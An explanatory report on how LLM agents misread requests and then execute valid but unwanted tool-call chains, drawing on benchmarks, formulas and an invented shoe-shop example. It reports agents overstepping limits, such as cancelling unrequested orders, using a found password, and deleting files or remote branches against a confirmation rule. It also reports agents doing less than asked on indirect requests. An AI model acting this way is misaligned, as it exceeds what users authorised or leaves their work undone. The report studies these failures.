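# How misreading a request at the first step leads LLM agents into the wrong chain of tool calls

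## From a request to a chain of tool calls, and the ways a request is misread

An LLM agent is a program in which a large language model (LLM), the kind of system behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, operates other software as well as writing text. People use agents to edit code, tidy files, book and cancel travel, and handle orders in online shops. The user writes a request in ordinary language, and the agent turns it into a series of software operations. Early on, the agent has to interpret what the user wants. If it gets this wrong, every operation that follows can run without an error and still produce a result the user didn't want.

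### The agent loop

Most agents work by repeating a short cycle. *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes the version in Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. The software around the model first assembles a prompt, the text the model works from. The prompt contains standing instructions from the developer, a description of every available tool, a few facts about the working environment, such as the current folder, and finally the user's message. Each tool description gives the tool's name, a line about what it does, and the values it accepts, including which are required. One weather tool in Bolin's example requires a latitude and a longitude.

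The model then produces either a message for the user or a tool call, a structured instruction that contains a tool's name and the values to pass to it, called arguments. The surrounding software, not the model, executes the call, appends the call and its result to the prompt, and sends the longer prompt back to the model, which chooses again. In Bolin's example, a user wants an architecture diagram added to a project's README file. The model first calls a command-line tool to print the file and receives the contents before deciding what to do next.

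The cycle stops when the model writes a message instead of a call. The message usually reports finished work, but the agent can also use it to ask the user for clarification. The user may hear nothing until then, and Bolin points out that a single turn could run to hundreds of calls. The full record of a run, from the request through the calls and their results, is called its trajectory.

The loop has no separate step for working out what the user meant. The model's interpretation may appear in its written reasoning, or only in the first tool it picks.

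### A return that should have been an exchange

In an invented case, a shopper writes to a shoe shop's agent, "Can you send back the blue shoes and get me a 9?" Her pair is an 8 and it pinches. She wants to exchange it for the same shoes one size up, and the shop has a tool for exchanges. The agent reads her message as two separate requests, a return and a new purchase, and makes five tool calls.

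| Tool call | Arguments | Result |
| --- | --- | --- |
| `find_order` | customer 4471, "blue shoes" | order 8812: one pair, size 8, bought on sale for $60 |
| `create_return` | order 8812, blue shoes | return label ready |
| `issue_refund` | order 8812, $60 | refund accepted, five days |
| `search_item` | same model, blue, size 9 | in stock, $85 |
| `place_order` | that item, size 9, card on file | order confirmed |

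Nothing here would be flagged as an error, because the order exists, the refund matches the price paid, and the new shoes are the right model in the right size. But an exchange would have kept the sale price. With a return and a new order, the shopper pays $85 today, gets $60 back next week, and is $25 worse off. The agent accurately tells her that her return is set up and a size 9 is on its way.

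Checking that a tool call is valid offers little protection against a misread request. *Safeguarding LLM Agents from Misalignment through Provenance Analysis* (She, Liang and Kang, 2026) represents a call as a tool *t* and an assignment *a* of values to that tool's parameters. A call is valid in the ordinary sense when *a* belongs to *A*ₜ, the set of all well-formed assignments for *t*. That condition does not include the user's request, *q*, so a well-formed `issue_refund` call is valid whether the shopper asked for a refund, an exchange or the shop's opening hours.

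The invented shop resembles the retail half of τ-bench, a widely used test of customer-service agents. That half has 115 tasks, including returns and exchanges, according to *FAMA* (Saeidi, Mishra and colleagues, 2026). The pattern also goes well beyond shopping. *Beyond Fluency* (Sinha, Das and colleagues, 2026), a position paper drawing on industrial systems, argues that a small error at the start of a ten-turn search can make the result irrelevant even though each later step looks logical on its own. The argument is based on experience and other people's papers, and the paper does not measure how often this happens.

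### What "misaligned" means for a tool chain

The five calls form a misaligned tool chain, which is a series of tool calls that serves something other than the user's intent, even if each call is valid. Intent is what the user wants done, including limits they would state if asked.

In AI safety, "misaligned" usually describes what a system is trying to do. Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher, said on the podcast AXRP (2021) that a system is misaligned if it isn't trying to do what we want it to do. By that definition the shoe shop's agent is aligned, because it was trying to help, even though it got the errand wrong.

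Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, an engineering article about a permission system for the company's coding agent, separates the two ideas in a similar way. It reserves "a misaligned model" for one that pursues a goal of its own, which the company said it had not seen in practice when it published the article, and lists overeager agents and honest mistakes as separate categories. By contrast, She and colleagues use "misalignment" for actions that depart from the user's intent through misunderstanding or unjustified assumption, without malice. A misaligned tool chain is misaligned in their sense, so the term does not imply that the model wanted the shopper to lose $25.

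### Kinds of misreading

A misreading is an interpretation of the request that differs from the user's intent, whether or not the wording was clear. The shoe agent got the task itself wrong. *HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)* (2026), a test of whether agents know when to ask for help, counts this as a type of failure, in which the agent redefines the goal from the outset and does not recognise that it has done so. She et al. give a starker example, in which a user asks an agent to request $30 from Daniel and the agent calls the tool that sends money. The model may have misunderstood "request", or it may have understood the word and chosen the wrong tool, but the call alone doesn't show which.

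Sometimes the agent is wrong about whether the user wants anything done. "Can you send back the blue shoes" is an order phrased as a question. "Can I still send back the blue shoes?" has almost the same words, but the shopper who writes it wants a yes or a no. An agent that takes it for an order prints a return label. Requests for drafts can go wrong in the same way. For example, a user asks for a draft reply to their landlord, intending to review it first, and the agent sends it.

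Linguists call what a speaker is doing with a sentence its illocutionary force, which can differ from what the grammar suggests. *DRInQ* (2026) tests how well models grasp implied meaning, building on the fact that a sentence phrased as a question may be a request, a warning or an invitation. Designers of agents still have to decide how an agent should treat such sentences. Anthropic's permission checker treats "can we fix this?" as a question, so those words alone do not authorise the agent to change anything.

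That is a sensible default for a checker whose job is to block dangerous actions, but it would fail as a general rule for agents because people often ask for things without an imperative. *How Do Agentic LLMs Decide to Call Tools?* (2026) tests 600 requests with no explicit action verb, including statements that begin "I haven't gotten to", and examines 160 on which the open model Qwen3-8B called a tool. Agents can also misread a request by being too cautious. *Lost in the Request* (2026) compares differently worded versions of the same tasks and finds that indirect and formal requests mainly led agents to complete fewer of the required actions.

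An agent can also understand the task but act on the wrong target. *What LLM Agents See and What Users Say* (Zhao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a user who asks to cancel Sophia Silva's flight reservation when two reservations match that name. An agent can also misjudge the scope of a request. Asked to "send back the blue shoes", it might return the whole order. In one of the incidents behind Anthropic's checker, a user asked an agent to clean up old branches (parallel lines of work in a code project), and it targeted the copies on the shared server when the user may have meant only the local ones.

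The smallest misreadings affect a single argument in a tool call. A British size 9 shoe is bigger than an American 9, so an agent that confuses the two could understand that a shopper wants an exchange, choose the right tool and the right style of shoe, and still send her a pair that doesn't fit.

Another kind of misreading is the silent guess, as when the blue shoes are out of stock in a 9 and the agent sends navy ones without asking. She and colleagues give the example of a user who tells an agent to "handle" a request. The agent decides that this means paying overdue tickets, when it could as easily have meant rejecting them or showing them to the user. The kinds overlap. A British 9 is a wrong argument, and it is also a silent guess if nothing in the shopper's account shows which sizing she uses.

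### Gaps in the request

Vague requests cause some misreadings, but not all of them. An underspecified request omits something the agent needs to act as the user wants. She et al. call a request underspecified when it and its context together do not contain enough information to determine a single intended series of actions. They distinguish this from ambiguity, which is a property of the language itself. For example, "Get me a 9" is underspecified in a shop that sells both British and American sizes, but not in a shop that sells only one of them.

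So misreading is an error in how the agent interprets a request, which is separate from whether the request was underspecified. An agent given an underspecified request can still get it right by asking for the missing details or guessing them correctly. It can also misread a request that left nothing out.

*AgentRx* (Barke, Goyal and colleagues, 2026) provides a checklist of yes-or-no questions for labelling failed runs. A run counts as "intent–plan misalignment" only if the agent misunderstood the user's goal or constraints. If the agent went ahead without a specific piece of missing information, such as a date or an account number, the run counts as "under-specified user intent" instead.

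Tang, Chen and colleagues (2026) classify many such cases differently in *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users*. They collected 16,118 episodes of friction from 20,574 real coding sessions, counting an episode only when the developer objected or corrected the agent in the log. In 26.95% of episodes, the agent misread the developer's intent. But 44.10% of those misreadings trace to a gap in the instruction, as when a developer asked for pagination, meaning pages to click through, and the agent built an endlessly scrolling page. These cases, roughly 12% of all episodes, could change category under a checklist like Barke and colleagues'.

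The definition of misreading above follows Tang and colleagues in counting a wrong guess, however reasonable it was. That is a choice, and even careful people have trouble applying any such definition. When two members of Tang's team independently labelled the same 100 episodes, they agreed on the form of the failure 79% of the time and on its cause only 65% of the time. A language model labelled the full set and matched the researchers' agreed cause labels 72% of the time. The 44.10% figure is a fair indication that gaps matter a great deal in coding work, but I would not treat it as precise.

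### Doing more than the user asked

Suppose the agent makes the exchange correctly, then cancels the shopper's other order, a pair of size 8 boots, because it assumes they won't fit either. Anthropic's article calls this overeager behaviour, where the agent understands the goal but takes actions the user would not approve, for example by using a password it happened to find. Barke and colleagues distinguish this from misreading a request by asking whether the agent's end goal matches the user's. If it does, but the agent added steps nobody called for, they classify the error as a failure to follow the plan. Tang and colleagues also count overreach separately, at 10.20% of episodes.

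These categories are less distinct than they look, because a user's limits are part of her intent. If the shopper would have said "leave my boots alone" when asked, an agent that cancels them has also misjudged what she wanted. Anthropic's article attributes one deletion of remote branches to a misinterpreted instruction and, in the next sentence, to overeagerness.

*ForesightSafety-SAGE* (Jia, Tong and colleagues, 2026) treats "intent misinterpretation" as a separate category from harmful side effects, drifting goals and unauthorised decisions. In its example for that category, a simulated user first asks an agent running on Gemini 2.5 Flash for a list of old files that might be worth clearing out, and the agent prepares a comparison. The user then tells it to remove the largest and longest-unused batch directly, without item-by-item confirmation, and it does. The benchmark classifies this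 as turning a review into a deletion, but the second message did ask for deletion. The agent broke a standing rule against removing files without explicit confirmation, which looks more like exceeding its authority than misunderstanding the user.

### When the tools are the problem

An agent may understand the request and then misread what a tool returns. In an example from Barke and colleagues, an agent looks up a product and reports 11 available T-shirt options, but a recount of the tool's data gives a different number. They identify this failure by checking whether the agent's reasoning contradicts the tool's output or leaves out a crucial part of it. Saeidi and colleagues also list errors in extracting information from complicated tool outputs separately from misinterpretations of the context.

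Sophia Silva's reservation shows that the two can be hard to tell apart. Zhao and colleagues kept the request fixed and varied what the search returned. When the search displayed one reservation and a count of two matches, 23 of 36 earlier models went ahead in more than half of their runs. When it listed both reservations, only 6 did. A difference that large has to come from the display. It is hard to say whether the agents that went ahead had misread "the reservation" as the one in view or had failed to use the count. Most of them could report the count correctly when asked about it separately.

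The newest models in the study, Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-6.1 Sol and GPT-6 Astra, always opened the second reservation when they saw the count of matches, and never cancelled. When the search returned only the first match and gave no sign of another, the same models cancelled in 93 to 100% of runs.

Zhao and colleagues prove that better reading could not have helped in the limiting case. If everything an agent is able to look up has the same distribution whether one record fits or two, then

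P(acts before its first question | one record) = P(acts before its first question | two records)

for any agent whatsoever. It can ask every time, including all the times when there is nothing to ask about, or it can sometimes cancel the wrong person's flight. In practice a stray detail in the record may give the game away, so the equality is a limit that real searches only approach. But a wrong-target failure behind such a search is weak evidence that the model misunderstood anybody.

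Finally, a call can arrive wrong even when the model gets everything right, because the model only writes the call and other software carries it out. If a faulty connector between the agent and the shop turned a correct "size 9" into the code for a size 6, the shopper would receive the same wrong size, and rewording her request would not have prevented it. To distinguish this error from a misread argument, someone has to compare what the model wrote with what the tool received, since a log of the latter alone is not enough.

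## Why a wrong first reading can outlast the steps that follow

The shoe shop's agent made one mistake, which was to misread an exchange as a return and a new purchase. It then made five sound tool calls, but none of them corrected the mistake. A simple illustrative formula, with invented numbers, shows how this kind of error affects an agent's success rate.

Let *q* be the chance that the agent's first reading of a request is wrong, and *c* the chance that the agent or someone else catches a wrong reading and repairs it in time. The agent then takes *n* steps, and each goes right with probability *p*. It works from the right reading with probability (1 − *q*) + *qc*, which simplifies to 1 − *q*(1 − *c*). All the steps go right with probability *p*ⁿ, so

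success = *p*ⁿ × [1 − *q*(1 − *c*)]

Suppose the agent misreads one request in twenty and each task takes 20 steps.

| Success rate per step (*p*) | Success if nobody catches a misreading (*c* = 0) | Success if half are repaired (*c* = 0.5) | Share of failed runs that began with a misreading (*c* = 0) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.99 | 0.78 | 0.80 | 22% |
| 0.999 | 0.93 | 0.96 | 73% |
| 1 | 0.95 | 0.975 | 100% |

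If nobody catches the misreadings, even perfect execution can't lift success above 0.95. The last column shows that as agents get better at executing steps, misreadings go from causing a minority of their failures to causing most of them. This assumes *q* stays fixed as *p* rises, but a model that gets better at using tools may well get better at reading requests too.

*Intent Mismatch Causes LLMs to Get Lost in Multi-Turn Conversation* (Liu, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) divides success in much the same way, into inferring what the user wants and carrying it out. Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), a different group from the one behind *Beyond Fluency*, also use the *p*ⁿ part in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*. They calculate that an agent can finish tasks of up to about ln *s* / ln *p* steps at a target success rate *s*. With *p* at 0.999, that is 693 steps for a 50% target and 105 for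 a 90% target.

Including the 5% of requests that the agent misreads lowers the first figure only slightly, to about 642 steps, but cuts the second to 54. Misreadings therefore have little effect on a measure set at 50% success. METR, an organisation that tests AI agents, uses that threshold for its best-known measure, which *The Ineliminable Anchor* (2026) describes as the task length at which an agent succeeds half the time. The agent in this example can't reach 96% reliability at any task length, because misreadings alone make it fail 5% of the time.

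### Where the formula fails

The formula treats a reading as either right or wrong, but a reading can be partly right, as when the agent understands the errand but gets the shoe size wrong. It also assumes that one failed step ruins the run. Agents often retry a failed search or fix a malformed call, so the formula underestimates how often execution succeeds. Finally, it gives every step the same chance of success regardless of earlier steps, an assumption that Sinha and colleagues tested and found wrong.

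Its treatment of *c* is too generous in assuming that checking for misreadings never does harm. *The Ineliminable Anchor* points out that asking a model to reconsider can spoil a correct answer. If a check makes the agent abandon a correct reading with probability *r*, the bracket becomes 1 − *q*(1 − *c*) − (1 − *q*)*r*. When misreadings are rare, the check therefore helps only if *r* is very small. In the example, a check that repairs half of all misreadings adds 2.5 percentage points, but the whole gain disappears if *r* is above about 2.6%.

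The agent also cannot reliably do the checking alone. *The Horizon Gap* (2026), a survey of agents on long tasks, reports that self-correction without outside feedback does not reliably improve reasoning and can make it worse. It also discusses a hypothesis that stronger models make fewer but deeper errors, which self-correction is especially bad at fixing. If that is right, *c* could fall as models improve.

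### What a tool result can reveal

It is tempting to think that the tools will expose a misreading sooner or later. Whether they do depends on what comes back. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a belief on new evidence, gives the condition:

odds of an exchange after the result = odds before × P(result | she wants an exchange) / P(result | she wants a return and a new purchase)

Say the agent puts the chance that the shopper wants an exchange at 20%, or odds of 1 to 4. It calls `find_order` and gets back one pair, size 8, bought on sale for $60. The shop would have that record whichever she meant, so the two probabilities are equal, the fraction is 1, and the odds are still 1 to 4. (Sale buyers may be slightly more likely to want exchanges, which would put the fraction slightly above 1.) The agent now has the order number and the price, but no evidence about which reading is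 right. The return label and refund calls are no more informative, because their success depends on the shop's rules.

The fourth call, `search_item`, differs from the earlier ones because it shows that the same shoe in a 9 now costs $85. Few people would ask for a refund and then pay $25 more for the same model. Suppose 40% of shoppers who want an exchange see a price rise like this, compared with 4% of those who want a return and a new purchase. The fraction is then 10, the odds become 10 to 4, and the chance that she wants an exchange rises to 71%.

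By then the refund has gone through. The agent would also have to notice the clue, and an LLM may not, because it isn't the ideal reasoner that Bayes' rule describes. And the agent chooses its calls to suit the reading it already has, so one that has settled on a return has no reason to open the exchange tool and discover that a swap would be free. The extreme case is the second reservation that Zhao and colleagues hid from their agents, where no available result could have distinguished the two possibilities.

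An agent can't get evidence it doesn't have yet by thinking longer before its first call. *The Tasteful Agent* (2026) tests models on forks in long tasks, where the right choice depends on how the later work turns out. Raising the reasoning effort from the lowest setting to the highest changed accuracy by −0.2 percentage points for GPT-5.6 Sol and +2.2 for GPT-5.6 Luna. Both models reasoned longest at the forks where they were least accurate, which suggests they could detect that these were hard. The forks concern how to do the work, not what a user meant, but an agent facing an ambiguous request is in a similar position because it also has to choose before the later evidence arrives.

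### Calls that cannot be undone

Before the agent issues the refund, it can easily fix the misreading by cancelling the return label and starting an exchange. Afterwards, it has to cancel the new order and restore a sale price on an order that the shop may already have closed, which probably requires a member of staff. Each repair can also fail. At *p* = 0.99, at least one of five extra calls goes wrong in about 5% of runs. Some actions can't be undone, such as emailing the landlord a reply that the user wanted to read first.

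So "in time", in the definition of *c*, usually means before the first call that the agent can't take back. If *k* steps come before that call and each has a chance *d* of exposing the misreading, then

*c* = 1 − (1 − *d*)ᵏ

If *d* is 0.1 at every step, *c* is 0.19 after two steps and 0.65 after ten. In practice, *d* varies much more between steps. In the shoe shop, it is close to zero for the order lookup and fairly high for the price search, so the sequence of calls matters more than their number. An agent that looked up the price of a size 9 before refunding anything would make the same five calls but see the one useful clue while it could still act on it. Sinha and colleagues likewise regard self-correction as promising for tasks where mistakes are easy to undo.

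### Early guesses that stay in the conversation

An agent may also fail to change course after it receives the missing information. The best-known evidence comes from *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation*, in which Laban, Hayashi and colleagues (2025) cut 600 complete instructions from existing tests into pieces they call shards. One instruction asks for a playlist with 20 minutes of Taylor Swift and 15 of Maroon 5. In the sharded version, the user first asks for a 35-minute playlist, then for some Taylor Swift, then for some Maroon 5, and only later says how many minutes each artist should get.

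A second model played the user and revealed at most one piece of the instruction per turn. The researchers ran 15 models on six kinds of task, ten times per instruction, for more than 200,000 conversations. Performance was 39% lower on average when the instruction arrived in pieces than when it arrived whole. As a control, the researchers put all the pieces into a single message as a list, and the models kept 95.1% of their original performance, so the rewording explains little of the drop.

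One of the six tasks was writing tool calls, where some models' scores fell sharply. GPT-4.1 dropped from 94.7% to 62.9%, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet from 95.4% to 33.3%.

The models tended to guess early. In the coding and maths tasks, conversations in which the model first attempted an answer in the first fifth scored 30.9 on average, against 64.4 when it waited until the last fifth. This is only a correlation, since the instructions that lead to early attempts may differ from the rest. In the other four tasks, this comparison was impossible because the models usually attempted an answer immediately.

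A further experiment gives stronger evidence that the guesses persist. At the end of the conversation, the simulated user restated every requirement in one message. According to the conference version of the paper by Laban, Hayashi and colleagues (2026), the user also told the model in this message that its earlier solutions were wrong. GPT-4o's score on four tasks rose from 59.1% to 76.6%, but it scored 90.9% when given the same list of requirements with no earlier conversation. The restatement and correction therefore recovered a little over half of the loss.

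Liu and colleagues dispute the diagnosis. They consider an early guess sensible for a model trained to be helpful, and they blame a simulated user who never objects when the guess is wrong. A model may take the user's next fragment as approval of what it has just written. This criticism of the main experiment is fair, but it doesn't explain the shortfall after the user has told the model outright that it was wrong. A more serious limit for this report is that the models only wrote tool calls and never ran any. The experiment shows that a model's earlier text can make it stick to a guess, but not how much a real tool result would reduce that effect.

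Newer models still show the effect, though somewhat less. When Laban's team repeated the test on models from GPT-5 onward, the average drop was 33% (The Decoder, *Even frontier LLMs from GPT-5 onward lose up to 33% accuracy*). *What if LLMs Ate Their Words* (Li, Li and colleagues, September 2026) found a gap of 13.7 percentage points for GPT-5.6 Luna and 16.4 for Grok 4.5, compared with 19.3 for the much older GPT-4o. It tested no GPT-6 model.

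Li and colleagues also tested whether the models' own earlier replies hurt their performance. They replayed finished conversations with each of those replies replaced by the word "Acknowledged", then had the model write its final answer again. This raised scores by only 2.7 points across all tasks, but by 22.3 points on tool calls. On code it lowered scores by 13.3 points, presumably because earlier drafts of a program are worth keeping. For tool calls, then, a good part of the damage comes from the model's earlier replies.

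The damage came from later replies as well as the first. Li and colleagues took 157 failed conversations on tasks with a right or wrong answer, blanked one of the model's replies at a time and let the model continue. In 48.4% of the conversations, at least one such change turned the failure into a success, though some of these reversals were luck, since each conversation had about six retries. Earlier replies mattered only slightly more than later ones, and most of the conversations that improved had several replies whose removal helped. This is more consistent with the model repeating a wrong guess than with a single mistake at the start.

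Training can reduce the problem. *Found in Conversation* (2026) reports that teaching the small model Llama-3.1-8B to wait for the full instruction before answering raised its score on instructions given in pieces from 44.7% to 71.7%.

### Errors that breed errors

Sinha and colleagues studied a different kind of persistence, using a task designed to require no interpretation. The model gets a dictionary that maps common five-letter words to numbers. On each turn, it receives a word, looks up its number and adds that number to a running total. Nearly all the models got the first turn right almost every time. But by turn 15, even Qwen3-32B, the best model in the first experiment, had completed fewer than half of its runs without an error.

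To find out why, the researchers rewrote the conversation history so that a chosen share of the model's past answers was wrong, then measured its accuracy at turn 100. They counted an answer as correct if the model updated its previous total correctly, even if that total was wrong. The more errors they inserted, the less accurate the model was. Larger models handled a long, error-free history better, but not a history full of mistakes. This is probably because LLMs learn to continue a text in the way it has been going, so a history full of wrong sums makes another wrong sum more likely.

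In the formula, *p* falls after an error instead of staying constant. It is much less clear whether the same happens after a misreading. Every call in the shoe shop's history worked, so the model has no visible mistakes to imitate. Sinha and colleagues also read through labelled failures from three agent tests and judged that 20 to 48% of them, depending on the test, resembled the effect. They acknowledge that deciding which steps were correct in such runs is subjective.

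The effect disappeared when the Qwen3 models ran with "thinking" switched on, which makes them reason at length before each answer. Accuracy at turn 100 held steady even when every earlier answer was wrong. The difficulty of each step also matters. In October, *Context Injection and Long-Horizon Reliability* (2026) described a simpler task, adding 1 to a written counter, in which the same family of models kept an accurate count.

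Wrong answers in a model's history can still make current models less accurate. In *Pigeonholing*, Nam, Chidambaram and colleagues (2026) planted wrong answers in the histories of GPT-4.1, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, then posed the same problem again. Accuracy fell by an average of 36% in coding and 37% in spatial reasoning. Gemini's accuracy in spatial reasoning fell even though its thinking was turned on, with a limit of 2,048 tokens (word fragments).

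A difference between the two designs may explain the conflict. Each turn in Sinha's task brings a new sum, so a thinking model can work it out without using its earlier answers. In Nam's task, the history already contains an answer to the question the model is given. A misread request is more like Nam's task, because the question of what the user wants stays the same at every step and the history already contains an answer to it.

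An agent can also carry a single value, such as an order number, from one step to later ones. In *Can Mechanistic Interpretability Help Explain LLM Agent Failures?*, Aghzal, Geva and colleagues (2026) studied a small web-browsing agent built on Qwen2.5-7B. In half of its valid steps, the agent reused a value from an earlier step, and it could retrieve that value from its own action history when the researchers scrambled the list of actions on the page. This helps when the value is right, but a wrong one could spread through a run in the same way.

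### When a majority vote repeats the mistake

A common way to make a model more reliable is to run it several times and take the most frequent answer. For an agent, the vote has to be on plans before any are carried out, because five runs that each issue a refund would issue five refunds. Whether voting removes misreadings depends on how they are distributed across the runs.

If the model has a 5% chance of misreading any request, independently each time, a majority of five samples will be wrong only about 0.1% of the time. But the same 5% average could come from a model that always misreads one request in twenty and reads the rest correctly, in which case voting changes nothing. If a particular wording misleads the model in 90% of samples, a vote among five raises the error rate to 99%.

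Liu and colleagues argue that when a request leaves something out, a model falls back on what an average user would want, so it will consistently misread a user who isn't average. They cite Laban's experiment, in which models of very different strength suffer a similar relative loss. They put the loss at about 60%, but that is roughly the share of performance the models kept. Similar losses are also weak evidence of consistent misreading, because two models can lose the same share of tasks by failing on different ones.

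In Laban's repeated runs, by contrast, a model given the same instruction in pieces had good and bad runs about 50 points apart on average, so many of the wrong guesses were not inevitable. Some of that gap comes from the simulated user, whose wording varied between runs. Voting should help only with wrong guesses that vary from run to run, and an average success rate can't show whether a system's guesses do.

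The samples also need to start from the request alone, because an agent that has already written down its interpretation is likely to repeat it. Nam and colleagues asked Claude Sonnet 4.6 for 50 solutions to each of five programming problems and got between 3 and 45 different programs per problem. After they placed a working solution in the history as the model's own earlier answer, repeated over five turns, the model wrote the same program all 50 times for three of the five problems.

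## Experiments that change the wording of a request

If a particular wording makes an agent misread a request almost every time, voting across repeated runs cannot correct the error. To find out how often this happens, researchers reword a request without changing its meaning and check whether the agent still makes the same tool call. A difference counts as an effect of wording only if it is larger than the differences between repeated runs of an identically worded request.

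Rewording a request can lower an agent's score even when its tool call is correct. Suppose the shopper writes "I need a 9 instead of these blue shoes" in place of her original message. The agent might choose a different tool, or it might choose the same tool and pass a different argument, such as "navy" for "blue". It might also pass "9" when the scoring program's answer key lists only "size 9", and the program would then mark a correct argument as wrong.

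### Nine models and 200 reworded requests

In *On the Robustness of Agentic Function Calling*, Rabinovich and Anaby-Tavor (2025) took 200 requests from the Berkeley Function Calling Leaderboard (BFCL), a widely used test of whether models write correct tool calls. Each request comes with a few tool descriptions and a list of acceptable argument values. The researchers had Llama 3.1 70B rephrase every request while keeping its names and numbers. One of them checked 50 rephrasings by hand and found no change of meaning.

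Nine models then wrote a call for each version, and a program compared the tool and arguments with the answer key. The program did not run the tools, so the test can't show whether a later step would have corrected a wrong call.

| Model | Original wording | Reworded | Relative drop | Original wording, similar tools added |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 96.5% | 82.5% | 15% | 92.5% |
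| Llama 3.3 70B | 94.5% | 78.5% | 17% | 90.5% |
| DeepSeek-V2.5 | 96.5% | 83.5% | 13% | 95.0% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 97.5% | 85.0% | 13% | 96.5% |
| Granite 3.1 8B | 94.5% | 77.0% | 19% | 87.0% |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 92.5% | 76.5% | 17% | 87.0% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 91.5% | 84.5% | 8% | 89.0% |
| GPT-4o mini | 92.5% | 76.5% | 17% | 87.0% |
| o1-mini | 90.5% | 77.0% | 15% | 88.5% |

The relative drops in the table are calculated from the scores. The paper reports a drop of 11% for Claude 3.5 Haiku, but the model's scores give 17%. Haiku's three scores are also identical to GPT-4o mini's, so the misprint may be in the scores rather than the percentage.

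Rewording the requests lowered the models' scores by about 14 percentage points on average, but Rabinovich and Anaby-Tavor attribute most of the failures to how the answers were scored. They found that 70 to 90% of the errors were argument values that did not match the answer key. For example, one request asked about humidity in "Miami,Florida", and the key accepted "Miami", "Miami, Florida" and even "FL" alone. When the request was reworded to say "Miami,FL", the models wrote "Miami, FL", which the program marked wrong because it was not in the key.

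Their numbers fit that explanation. Llama 3.1 70B failed on 7 of the original requests and 35 of the reworded ones. If 70 to 90% of those 35 were argument mismatches, only about 4 to 10 failures were of any other kind, roughly as many as before the rewording. But the paper does not report how many of the mismatched values were correct, so some may be real mistakes. A scorer that compares meanings would help separate the correct values from the mistakes, and the researchers leave that to future work.

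The last column of the table shows a smaller drop, but more of it comes from real errors. The researchers kept the original wording of the requests and added about three similar tools to each, raising the average number available from 2.7 to 5.6. Scores fell by 1 to 8%. Depending on the model, 23 to 56% of the failures were calls to the wrong tool. When asked for Manchester United's ranking in the Premier League, one agent fetched the entire league table even though a tool for a single team's ranking was available.

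### Paraphrase tests on newer models

Those nine models were near the top of the leaderboard in January 2025 and are now old. Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, tested 15 models on two agent benchmarks. As an example of a harmless rephrasing, they give "cancel my subscription" and "end my plan". Their measure of robustness to rewording is

*R* = min(accuracy on paraphrased requests / accuracy on original requests, 1)

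A score of 1 means that rewording did no measurable harm. Because the ratio is capped at 1, chance gains count as no change while chance losses count in full, so the average across models would fall slightly below 1 even if wording made no difference. An agent can also score 1 when rewording changes which tasks it fails, for example if it fails 20 tasks in the original wording and 20 different tasks in the new wording.

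Rabanser and colleagues conclude that recent gains in capability have brought only small improvements in reliability. They single out consistency between runs and the ability to predict failure for urgent work, but not robustness, the category that includes rewording. This is mild evidence that paraphrases are not the main problem for recent agents.

Some newer tests combine several changes, which makes a drop in score hard to attribute to any one of them. *ReliabilityBench* (2026) starts with synonyms, adds reordering and distracting details at the next level, and adds full paraphrases and corrections at the top level. *AgentRobustBench* (2026) has a cleaner design because it tests paraphrased requests and paraphrased tool descriptions separately on the same 199 tasks.

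Zheng, Wu and Chang (2026), in *ToolRobustBench*, compared the effects of altering requests with those of altering tool descriptions, tool results and the conditions under which tools run. Some of the altered requests were indirect or incomplete, and others contained distractions or contradicted themselves. Across seven models, altered tool results did the most damage. This comparison depends on how severe each alteration was, since there is no common scale for a misleading search result and an indirect request.

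The scoring program in this test attributes each failure to the earliest stage it can identify. If an agent picks the wrong tool and fills in wrong arguments as a result, the program records tool selection as the source. It can't identify any stage before tool selection, so an agent that misunderstood the user would get the same label as one that misunderstood a tool description.

Paraphrase tests also vary in how much they change the wording. Replacing "Florida" with "FL" cannot create doubt about whether the user wants anything done, but a polite or indirect version of a request, like those that led to missing actions in *Lost in the Request*, can leave some doubt.

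### Searching for a wording that fails

In *INTENTEST*, Feng, Xu and colleagues (2025) searched for the rewordings most likely to cause an error. Their method, later renamed TAI3, goes through a tool's arguments one at a time. In one of their examples, a smart lock has a tool for giving guests access, and its arguments are the guests, a start time, an end time and whether the access is permanent.

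An LLM first divides the possible values of each argument into classes, which can be valid, invalid or underspecified. The agent should carry out the request if the value is valid, such as a proper date and time. It should refuse or warn the user if the value is invalid, such as an impossible date, and ask if the value is underspecified, as when the user gives no time. This idea comes from software testing, where a tester picks one value from each class because trying every possible value would take too long.

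For each class, the LLM writes a plain seed request with a known intent, such as letting Tom in for an hour from 10 a.m. tomorrow. It then writes reworded versions, and another LLM query filters out any that no longer match the intent.

Running an agent is slow, so the method ranks the surviving versions before trying them. A small language model reads each reworded request *u′* and calculates how probable the original intent is, one token at a time:

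score(*u′*) = Σᵢ log *P*(*I*ᵢ | *u′*, *I*₁ … *I*ᵢ₋₁)

*I*ᵢ is the *i*-th token of the written-out intent. If the intent has 20 tokens and the small model gives each a probability of 0.9, the score is −2.1. If a confusing version of the request lowers each probability to 0.6, the score falls to −10.2. The agent gets the lowest-scoring versions first, because wording that makes the intent harder for a small model to predict may also mislead a larger one. When a version causes an error, the method stores the tactic behind it for reuse. Stored tactics include hesitating between two options and splitting an amount across two sentences so that the agent has to add it up.

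Feng and colleagues tested 80 tools with 233 arguments, covering finance, healthcare, smart homes, logistics and office work. The agents ran on Llama 3.1 8B, GPT-4o mini and Qwen3-30B. Depending on the model and the field, the method found at least one error in 51 to 83% of valid classes, 46 to 85% of invalid ones and 51 to 82% of underspecified ones.

These figures give the share of classes in which the agent failed on at least one of up to five reworded requests, so they are higher than the error rate per request. If each of five attempts independently had a probability *e* of failing, the share would be 1 − (1 − *e*)⁵. In a comparison of different versions of the method, the share for valid classes was 63.5%, which would correspond to an *e* of about 18%. The rate for ordinary requests would be lower still, because the five attempts use the requests that the small model ranked as hardest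 in a larger batch.

A simpler method, in which the LLM revised its own rewordings without the ranking or the stored tactics, reached 55.6% in the same comparison. So the ranking and the stored tactics add about 8 points, and most of the errors appear without them. Because the simpler method also rewords the request, the comparison doesn't show how many errors would appear if the agent ran the unchanged seed request five times.

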